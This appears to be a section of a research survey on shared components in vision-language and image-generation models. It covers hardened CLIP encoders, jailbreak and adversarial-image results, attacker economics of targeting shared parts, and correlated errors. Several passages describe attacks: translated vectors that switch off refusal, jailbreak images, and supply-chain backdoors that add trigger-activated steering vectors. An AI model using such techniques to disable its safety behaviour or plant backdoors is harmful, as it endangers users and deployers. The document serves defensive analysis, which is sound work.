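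Kotama and colleagues describe earlier research in which Oozeer and colleagues translated vectors between language models, both to remove backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) and to switch off refusal of harmful instructions. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could be used for attack or defence, and warn that somebody could selectively disable a safety direction or apply it too broadly.

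A developer who publishes a safety vector for others to translate therefore publishes most of an attack as well. Keeping the vector secret would offer limited protection, since anyone with an open model and a set of paired prompts can compute a similar one. A developer who receives a vector also takes a risk, because they can't tell from its numbers what it will do in a new model. They have to test the translated version on harmful requests, on ordinary tasks and in each language the system supports.

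## Does hardening a shared encoder protect every system that uses it?

A developer who translates a safety vector has to fit and test a new map for every model. Repairing a shared part could be simpler. If many systems contain the same frozen encoder, one group could harden it and publish the new weights for other developers to swap in. But the rest of each system was trained on the old encoder's vectors, which limits how much the new encoder's vectors can differ from them.

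### How the repair fits into an existing system

Schlarmann and colleagues made a hardened CLIP for this purpose with a method called FARE. They start from the original encoder φ_Org and train a copy φ. For each training image x, the copy should make this loss small:

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖², over all images z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each training step searches for the slight change to an image that moves the new encoder's embedding farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. It then adjusts the new encoder's weights to bring the two embeddings closer.

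This loss makes the encoder both compatible and robust. Let η be the square root of the loss for x. One permitted choice of z is x itself, so ‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖ ≤ η. A clean picture therefore keeps nearly the same vectors as before, and the projector and language model can read them without retraining. Every altered version is also within η of the same point, so the shift Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) has length at most 2η. In the earlier example with two projectors, the attack moved the encoder's output by 3 units. With η = 0.5, the attack could move the output by at most 1 unit. In practice, training only approximates the maximum and reduces the loss on average, so it doesn't guarantee this protection for any individual image.

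FARE needs neither labels nor the text encoder. Schlarmann's group trained it with two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP. They compared it with TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues that trains the encoder to assign altered ImageNet pictures to the correct class. TeCoA's loss depends only on the direction of the encoder's output, so the output's length can change freely during training, but a projector uses the raw vector, including its length. With both methods trained at ε = 4/255, LLaVA's average score on unaltered images was 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

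### What LLaVA gained and lost

The scores in this table are LLaVA's averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets, so they mix CIDEr scores with percentages. The last column shows how often, in 150 attempts, an attacker made LLaVA output an exact sentence.

| LLaVA's encoder | Unaltered images | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 | Exact sentence at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
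| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0% |

The stronger version of FARE completely stopped the attacker from dictating LLaVA's output at this budget, but the attacker could still spoil LLaVA's answers and cut its score by about 60 percent. This fits the earlier explanation that dictating an answer takes a more precise shift than spoiling one. The same encoder raised OpenFlamingo's average score under attack at 4/255 from 0.4 to 14.3, but lowered its score on unaltered images from 53.0 to 47.5. The repair therefore helped two systems with different language models but left both easy to disrupt.

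Images made against the original encoder stopped working almost entirely. On photographs altered against OpenFlamingo, LLaVA scored 25.5 with the original CLIP and 108.8 with the stronger FARE encoder, about as well as on unaltered photographs. On photographs altered against LLaVA, OpenFlamingo's score rose from 8.3 to 75.7 with the same change. A developer who installs the new encoder can therefore expect protection from images already made against the old one. The tests didn't cover images made on one system with a FARE encoder and tried on another. Such images would probably work on the second system too, as with any other shared encoder.

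Systems that adopt the hardened encoder also inherit its weaknesses, which vary greatly with the task. Even without an attack, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1 to 27.6 percent, and the model became more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture. When Schlarmann's group used the encoder with CLIP's text half to classify pictures, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.9 to 70.4 percent. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, it fell from 62.6 to 18.3 percent, not far above guessing. The encoder could therefore be a reasonable choice for captioning photos but a poor one for mapping land use.

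Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, attribute such losses to the usual practice of hardening CLIP on a classification dataset. They instead train the encoder on a million image-text pairs from the web to match each altered image with its own caption, as in CLIP's original training. They report better robustness than earlier methods across 14 classification datasets. However, an encoder that classifies well won't necessarily work in an existing VLM without retraining, as TeCoA's results with LLaVA show.

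### Less protection against jailbreak images

Schlarmann and colleagues also made jailbreak images against LLaVA with each encoder and tested them on 40 harmful requests.

| Perturbation budget | Harmful answers, original CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

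At attack strengths up to 32/255, the images drew at most 3 more harmful answers from LLaVA with the FARE encoder than it gave without an attack. Schlarmann's group calls the test preliminary and warns that it might overestimate robustness, because jailbreak methods were still improving. The test also used few requests.

Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, put FARE and their own hardened encoder, Sim-CLIP+, into two versions of LLaVA with different language models. One of the three kinds of attack they tested used images made on MiniGPT-4. On the smaller LLaVA, this attack's success rate fell from 34 percent to 24 percent with FARE and to 19 percent with Sim-CLIP+. Results on the larger LLaVA were similar.

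Another attack was designed to provoke toxic language. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the larger LLaVA's average rate of toxic output was 20.8 percent with the original CLIP, 21.0 percent with FARE and 14.1 percent with Sim-CLIP+. At 128/255, a highly visible change, both hardened encoders roughly halved the rate.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested the hardened encoder FARE against the same toxic-language attack at two strengths, using about 1,200 prompts, and found that FARE helped against the weaker attack but not the stronger one. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, FARE reduced the number of toxic answers from 573 to 274. At 128/255, LLaVA gave more toxic answers with FARE (626) than with the original, undefended CLIP encoder (541).

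The results may disagree because Malik's group gave the attacker full access to each model. Hossain and Imteaj made their attack images on one LLaVA model and don't say that they made new ones for each encoder. If they reused images made against the original CLIP, their results at 128/255 would mainly show that old attacks stop working, as in the transfer tests. In that case, an attacker who knows which encoder a system uses could do much better.

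HADES, the remaining attack Hossain and Imteaj tested, puts the harmful request into the picture as text and combines it with harmful imagery and a perturbation. It succeeded on 82 to 96 percent of requests with the original encoder and on 64 to 74 percent with Sim-CLIP+. A hardened encoder can't do much about such pictures, because it is trained to ignore small changes and represent what a picture shows. Since these pictures do show something harmful, the language model has to refuse the request.

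### Does compatibility limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argue that plug-in encoders such as FARE can't become much more robust because they have to stay close to CLIP's original embedding space. For example, suppose two photographs differ by at most 8/255 at every pixel, but the original CLIP gives them embeddings a distance d apart. The picture halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. To be both robust and compatible, an encoder should give this middle picture nearly the same embedding as each photograph had originally, but any embedding is at least d/2 from one of the two. An encoder that doesn't have to preserve the old embeddings could give all three pictures similar vectors. Ordinary photographs are rarely this close to each other, so the example doesn't show how large the conflict is in practice.

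Malik and colleagues tested what an encoder could achieve without this constraint by training LLaVA's projector and language model around encoders that other researchers had hardened in different ways. Their main choice, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP but was trained on altered images throughout its training on web-scale image-text data. In some runs they also trained the whole model on altered images (adversarial training) while it was learning to follow instructions. They attacked each model at 8/255 with a strong combination of methods. The table gives average CIDEr on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets.

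| Encoder and training | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Original CLIP, adversarial training of the rest | 54.8 | below 1 | 36.6% | below 1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Smaller encoder hardened on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
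| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of the rest | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by about 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy. It also beat FARE on unaltered images. Malik's group found the same ranking in OpenFlamingo.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compatibility. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on captions and far more altered images than FARE, which was trained for only two passes over ImageNet. The smaller encoder in the table also didn't have to match CLIP's embedding space, yet it did worse than FARE. Removing that constraint is therefore not enough, and Malik and colleagues call large-scale training on altered images with text the critical factor. A fair test of the limit imposed by compatibility would apply FARE's loss to the same web-scale data. If the result still fell well short of AdvXLCLIP-L, compatibility would be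 the likely cause.

When the encoder was the original CLIP, adversarial training of the projector and language model cut captioning scores on unaltered images by almost half and left performance under attack near zero. These two components had to produce correct answers from vectors that no longer described the picture. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points under attack but slightly lowered performance on unaltered images.

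This worked best when the encoder stayed frozen. When Malik's group let it change during adversarial training, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. A developer who adopts a strong hardened encoder therefore has a new reason to freeze it, since further training can reduce its robustness.

### A quick repair or a stronger one

A developer can install FARE in an existing product by replacing one file and testing the result. AdvXLCLIP-L offers much better protection, but each developer has to train a projector and adapt a language model to it. This may be manageable for a small open model, but developers of large commercial VLMs would have to repeat an expensive stage of training and all the safety tests that follow, so most would probably wait for their next model.

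The stronger repair can still spread through sharing, but more slowly. One group can run the web-scale adversarial training and publish the encoder, and others can build their next systems on it. Meanwhile, the quick repair could protect systems already in use from the easiest attacks.

A plug-in encoder only fits systems that kept the original frozen. Qwen3-VL's developers trained its SigLIP 2 encoder further, so a hardened version of the published SigLIP 2 might not match what the rest of the model expects. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the further-trained encoder instead. This would avoid retraining the language model, but each developer would have to do it separately, and the sources so far report tests only on encoders that stayed frozen.

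### Text encoders in image generators

The same approach works for text. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, hardened CLIP's text encoder ψ against small spelling changes with a method called LEAF. Its loss has the same form as FARE's:

L(ψ, t) = max ‖ψ(t′) − ψ_Org(t)‖², over all texts t′ that differ from t by one character.

The researchers excluded changes that create a new English word, because turning "cat" into "car" should change the picture. On a news classification test, the share of articles that CLIP still classified correctly after the worst one-character change rose from 44.5 to 63.2 percent.

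They then put the hardened encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL without retraining either generator. SDXL has two text encoders, so they hardened both. When they changed one or more characters in a caption, SDXL's pictures matched the original caption better with the hardened encoders. In five examples with two changed characters, the original SDXL drew something completely different for two of the captions. The hardened version's pictures all resembled the intended ones, though with errors such as a wrong number of objects.

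Hardening one half of CLIP did not protect the other. When only the text half was hardened, image attacks at 2/255 still reduced classification accuracy to zero, and hardening only the image half didn't improve resistance to spelling changes. A system that uses both halves, such as a filter that compares pictures with a list of forbidden descriptions, needs both hardened. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test attacks that alter the picture and the text together.

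Hardened encoders resist accidents and tampering, but they don't make a generator refuse anything. A generator with a hardened encoder should draw a misspelled request for violence more faithfully than one with the original encoder. Removing a concept requires a different kind of change, one that alters the encoder's output only for prompts about that concept.

In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP text encoder to forget nudity even when a prompt was designed to bring it back. They then used the encoder unchanged in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in two customized generators, DreamShaper and Protogen. They report that it made attacks less successful in the customized generators too, without much loss of usefulness. Like the copied safety direction discussed earlier, this is evidence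 of transfer within one family of generators. The hardened encoder can't be used in FLUX.2 klein or Qwen-Image, because neither uses CLIP.

### What hardening leaves exposed

FARE does not change the language model. Even with no attack, LLaVA gave harmful answers to about a third of Schlarmann's 40 requests, whichever encoder it used. Hardening the vision encoder also can't block text suffixes or ordinary rewordings of a request, because text reaches the language model without passing through that encoder.

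Larger perturbations can also defeat a hardened encoder. FARE stopped every attempt to dictate LLaVA's output at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but in Malik and colleagues' tests such attacks largely succeeded again at 8/255. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L mostly resisted the 8/255 attacks. Hardening at one budget evidently gives limited protection at twice that budget, and attackers need not keep to the budget used in training.

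A system with several encoders may be only as safe as its weakest one. Malik's group combined the original CLIP with AdvXL-G, which was hardened at large scale. Under a moderately strong attack (4/255), LLaVA's captioning score was 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone and 18.1 with both. The combination did well on unaltered images, so a developer who tested only on those would think it was an improvement.

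Hardened encoders can also be more sensitive to ordinary image degradation. Malik and colleagues added simulated fog to photographs and found that, from the lightest to the densest fog, caption scores fell by 14 percent with the original CLIP, 84 percent with FARE and 61 percent with AdvXLCLIP-L. This matters for systems used outdoors, which are likely to encounter fog more often than attacks. Low contrast had a similar effect to fog, although the hardened encoders were slightly less affected by JPEG compression than the original.

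Systems that keep the original encoder gain nothing from a hardened one and may be vulnerable to attacks made against it. Malik's group made images against LLaVA with FARE and tested them on LLaVA with the original CLIP. The images lowered the second model's captioning score from 126.5 on unaltered photographs to 88.8 at 4/255 and 44.9 at 8/255. Images made against the original CLIP barely affected LLaVA with FARE. An attacker who targets the hardened encoder can therefore reach systems that adopted it and, less reliably, systems that didn't. The images made against FARE barely affected LLaVA with AdvXL-H, a separately hardened encoder (105.3 at 8/255, compared with 108.4 on unaltered photographs).

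Developers who can't replace an encoder can add random noise to each image before the model sees it. In Malik's tests, this raised the original LLaVA's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of models with hardened encoders, with little loss on unaltered images. The noise still helped when the attacker expected it and optimized the attack to work across many noisy copies of the image. But Malik and colleagues say the protection fails against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and they recommend it only when the attacker can't see how the operator processes images.

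People who run an open model themselves can also undo the repair. If a developer can install a repaired text encoder by swapping one file, a user who wants the concept it removed can restore the original just as easily. A hardened vision encoder is less likely to be undone this way, because the operator usually wants the protection and the attacker is somebody else. Shared repairs are therefore best suited to defending operators and users against outsiders, and do little to restrain operators who don't want them.

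## How much monoculture risk does sharing components create?

In a monoculture, many systems depend on the same component, so a repair or a fault in that component can reach many of them at once. Individual systems won't necessarily fail more often, but they tend to fail at the same time.

### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose 100 systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 1 per day, whether or not the systems share parts. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 10 systems fail on the same day is about 1 in 13 million, and the chance that all 100 fail is 10^−200. If every failure comes from one shared part, all 100 systems fail together on an average of 1 day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

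Most real cases fall between these extremes. Let s be the chance that something goes wrong with the shared part, such as a new attack on it, and let f be the chance that a given system with that part then fails. Each system's failure rate is p = sf. The table keeps p at 1 percent and varies f.

| f | s | Systems that fail together | Chance that at least 10 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
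| 0.5 | 2% | about 50 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% | about 10 | 5.5% |
| 0.01 (independent) | 100% | about 1 | below 0.00001% |

At f = 0.5, a failure of all 100 systems is practically impossible, but about 50 fail together on one day in 50. If one system has failed, f is also the chance that a given other system has failed too.

The experiments with altered images suggest that f depends on the type of failure. It is close to 1 when the attacker only wants an image made against CLIP to spoil the captions of systems that contain CLIP, and close to 0 for most jailbreak images. Sharing the same encoder can therefore create a large monoculture risk for one kind of failure and almost none for another.

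### When the shared part is the better target

The table treats the failure rate as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose that compromising one system is worth v to an attacker. An attack tailored to one system costs c and succeeds with probability q. An attack on the shared part costs C and works on a share f of the N systems that contain it. The attacker gains more from the shared part if

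fNv − C > qv − c,

which means

N > (q + (C − c)/v) / f.

If the two attacks cost the same and q = 1, the shared part is the better target when the attack works on more than one system on average. If q = 0.9 and the shared attack costs 5v more, the shared part is the better target only if there are at least 12 systems at f = 0.5, or at least 119 at f = 0.05.

An attacker with enough time and access could instead tailor an attack to each system. The shared attack is the better choice only if C < N(c − (q − f)v). With q = 0.9, f = 0.5 and tailored attacks that cost a tenth of v, the right-hand side is negative, so tailoring is better however many systems there are. Shared parts therefore matter most to attackers who can't study each target separately, for instance because the rest of each system is secret.

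Every developer who adopts a popular encoder raises N, which makes the encoder a more attractive target and increases the risk to its existing users. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse this effect for AI agents that run on one foundation model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks). In their analysis, the shared risk rises with the number of agents if the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number but the cost of the attack doesn't. They also find that operators whose agents can infect each other spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others. Their parameter values are illustrative, so the results indicate the direction of the effect but not the size of the risk.

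Attackers can also use several artifacts. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) scores a group of models by dividing the number of different attacks needed to compromise a chosen share of the group by the total number of models. If a single altered image is enough for a group of 20 models, the score is 1/20, or 0.05.

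In one experiment, researchers took 20 varied classifiers of handwritten digits and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. An attacker then needed fewer distinct images to fool 85 percent of the classifiers, even though each one was about as easy to attack individually as before. The classifiers shared no frozen components, so a shared teacher was enough to make their weaknesses overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report a similar effect in language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus.

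### From computer worms to hiring

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made the security version of this argument in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), warning about the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Backup machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that also works on them, so Geer and colleagues recommended using more than one kind of system.

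In a later article, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer (2005) calculated how quickly this risk grows when an infection spreads by itself. If each of y computers has a chance x of catching it from outside, and one infected machine infects the rest, the whole group is infected with probability 1 − (1 − x)^y. For 5,000 computers, that probability reaches one half when x is 1 in 7,200.

Unlike a worm, an altered image doesn't normally copy itself, so somebody has to deliver it to each system unless the systems pass content to one another. The comparison with worms therefore fits networks of AI agents better than it fits separate captioning products.

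Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without an attack or unexpected shock. In their model, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose has to hire the candidate it ranked second. If that firm ranked the candidates itself, it would often get its own first choice, who may well be better.

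They proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best by using it, even though the two firms would make better hires overall if neither did. The result depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't apply to two image captioners whose answers don't affect each other.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss in overall welfare in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

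### Do systems with shared parts fail the same people?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at monoculture from the side of the people whom the systems judge. They asked whether systems with common components fail the same individuals, and measured this with

H = Pr(all k systems fail the same person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k),

where pᵢ is the failure rate of system i. The denominator is the rate of joint failure expected under independence, so H = 1 means that failures coincide no more than by chance. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people, we would expect both to fail 1 percent. If they both fail 4 percent, H is 4. In the earlier table, any two systems at f = 0.5 have an H of 50.

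To test shared data, the researchers trained groups of models on credit and census records. The models in a group were trained either all on the same records or each on different records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised H across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. Average error rates were nearly the same either way, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the difference.

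The results for shared foundation models were mixed. The researchers used three methods to build one detector for earrings and another for necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Failures coincided most, as measured by H, when the models were trained from scratch without a foundation model. They coincided less with simple classifiers on a frozen CLIP encoder, and least with fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

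Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the CLIP-based models avoid them. If so, the experiment compares a shared encoder with a stronger form of data sharing, and it doesn't show how systems with nothing in common would behave.

For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks. They could compare failures only by gender group, not by individual, because the tasks used different texts. As before, freezing RoBERTa gave a higher H than fine-tuning it. A method that left 99.92 percent of the weights unchanged had about the same H as full fine-tuning, so the share of unchanged weights is a poor predictor of how often failures coincide.

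### Correlated errors without a known shared part

Larger studies of language models find that shared parts account for only some of the overlap in errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. This rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

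On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, average agreement on wrong answers was 60 percent, against 33 percent for random guesses. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but that can't explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

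Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When every firm picked a language model at random to rank the résumés, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.75^20, or 0.3 percent. Some of this gap is legitimate, because firms with the same job description should reject many of the same unsuitable people.

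Forecasting experiments show how little independent information several correlated models can add. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between agents that run on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single agent.

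Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The two studies measured errors differently, so the higher correlations here don't mean that different models agree more than copies of one model. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

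These results suggest that sharing components matters less than the simple argument implies. A developer who avoids every popular component may still get much the same mistakes from similar training data. But the results concern ordinary errors by language models, and an attacker who needs the target to use an exact copy of one encoder relies on something more specific than a shared tendency to err.

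### What can reduce correlated errors?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two causes of joint failure. The models may all fail because their shared data lack necessary information, or each may fail because of random choices during its own training.

Let q be the chance that a newly trained model gets a particular case wrong. If k developers train on separate datasets, all their models fail on that case with probability q^k. For q = 5 percent and three models, this is about 1 in 8,000. But this requires each developer to have enough separate data to train an accurate model.

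Training again on the same data with a new random seed helps only with the second cause. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for "replicable" methods, whose answer on a given case rarely changes with the dataset if the seed stays the same. If the chance of such a change between two datasets is ρ, then all k models fail together with probability at most

(2q + √ρ)^k,

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With q = 5 percent, ρ = 1 percent and three models, the limit is 0.8 percent on at least 90 percent of datasets. Replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually recommend splitting the data instead. Neither approach can supply missing information. If the data contain nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model may reject that group.

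Sharing a pretrained component can also make systems fail together. Suppose that 10 percent of the encoders a laboratory might have trained have a blind spot for some case. A system built on one of these fails on that case 90 percent of the time, and a system built on any other encoder fails 1 percent of the time. Three systems with separately trained encoders all fail about 0.1 percent of the time. If the three share one encoder, they all fail 7.3 percent of the time, although each system's own failure rate is unchanged.

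Cohen and colleagues point out that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair such a blind spot, so someone has to improve or replace the encoder. Their proofs cover yes-or-no classification, and they did not test the methods on real networks.

### How concentrated is reuse?

The attacker's calculation depends on N, which is hard to find out. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. CLIP ViT-L/14 accounted for 2.1 percent of downloads, the fourth-largest share. Among models created in the last year of the period, a package of text encoders for the FLUX image generators accounted for 1.2 percent.

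These shares may understate how widely developers reuse encoders. To exclude automated downloads, the researchers counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, which leaves out most later use of an old encoder. A copy packaged inside a larger model may also not count towards the encoder's downloads. In addition, one download can end up in a product with millions of users or in no product at all.

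Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of model downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell steeply. Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen reaching 14 percent of recent downloads. Qwen models matter here because several image generators use them as text encoders. Among the most popular models, image-embedding models such as CLIP fell from 14.8 percent of downloads in 2023 to 6.6 percent in 2025.

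Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on the same site. FLUX.1-dev had more direct descendants than any other model. Descendants that change only the generator still use its CLIP and T5-XXL text encoders.

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP-type encoders as the most common in VLMs and notes that many later models use SigLIP. But two encoders of the same type can have different weights, and there appears to be no published count of how many systems in use contain the same encoder weights. For most components, then, nobody can say whether N is above an attacker's threshold.

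### Defects planted in the component

An attacker can also publish a component with a hidden fault, which systems then inherit through normal reuse. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes model packages whose code adds a steering vector to the internal activations only when a trigger appears. The paper demonstrates the attack on tasks that include answering questions about images, detecting harmful content and generating pictures. Fine-tuning wouldn't remove the malicious code because it changes only the weights, but a developer could avoid that code by loading only the weights into trusted code. A backdoor in an encoder's weights should reach every system that keeps the encoder frozen, though, as with altered images, the effect won't always be the same. Further training might weaken such a backdoor, but developers can't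 rely on this, since the planted vocabulary entries described earlier survived light fine-tuning.

### The case for sharing

Popular components receive more scrutiny than obscure ones. Researchers have attacked CLIP more thoroughly than most encoders, and this work led to hardened versions of it. Scrutiny can produce published attacks as well as repairs, but a privately trained encoder may have the same weaknesses with nobody looking for them. Geer acknowledged a related advantage, that an organization with identical systems can manage its risks consistently.

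One repair can also be used in many systems, as with the hardened encoders, at least where developers kept the original encoder frozen and are willing to install the replacement. Systems that share an encoder are less uniform than computers that share an operating system. Their projectors and language models differ, which is probably why most jailbreak images don't transfer between them.

A shared part may also be better than what each developer could make alone. Suppose it halves the failure rate in the first example to 0.5 percent, but all 100 systems now fail together. The expected number of failures falls from 1 to 0.5. If the harm is proportional to the number of failures, sharing is better.

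If the harm grows with the square of that number, the average harm is 1.99 for the independent systems and 0.005 × 100² = 50 for the shared ones. The shared part would have to fail about 50 times less often than the separate ones for the average harm to be equal. Harm might grow this fast when users rely on one system to catch another's mistakes, as with a set of content filters. For unrelated apps that caption holiday photographs, harm probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of failures, and the benefits of a better encoder are likely to outweigh the risk.

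### Inventories, retests and disclosure

Deployers could keep an inventory of the components in each system, recording the exact version of the weights and whether anyone has trained them further. This would be hard to compile from current documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models on Hugging Face had no model card, the standard description of a model, and that derived models tended to have shorter cards than the models they came from.

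Even a complete inventory would miss some shared causes of failure. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity, and recommends comparing models' behaviour and checking the result against actual failures. A regulator could do this by giving several companies' systems the same test cases and calculating H. No single company can do so without access to its competitors' systems.

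The evidence for retesting after a swap is stronger. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* compares encoders paired with the same language model. Replacing CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels with a SigLIP 2 encoder at 512 pixels raised the average score from 49.8 to 54.5 and the score on questions about documents from 14.2 to 25.1, but lowered the score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, from 66.4 to 64.1. The difference in resolution probably explains some of these changes, but a deployer who looked only at the average would still miss the decline on MMBench. The hardened CLIP's poor results on satellite images show that a swap can lower performance on a single task far more.

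Disclosing which components a model uses would let downstream users know when a fault in one affects them. Notice of a fault would often have to pass through intermediaries. According to Longpre and colleagues, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models account for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Naming an encoder publicly also helps attackers, but the attacks on commercial models showed that keeping it secret offers limited protection. None of these studies measured whether disclosure makes repairs faster.

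Regulators could also limit dependence on a single component before anything goes wrong, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend for foundation models. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical, and models from different companies make correlated errors, so buying from several suppliers may add less diversity than it seems to. Limiting dependence is also hard in practice. Geer and colleagues urged governments to set an example with their own policies, and within weeks members of Congress were questioning the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture. Two years later, Geer noted that the department had more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft software.
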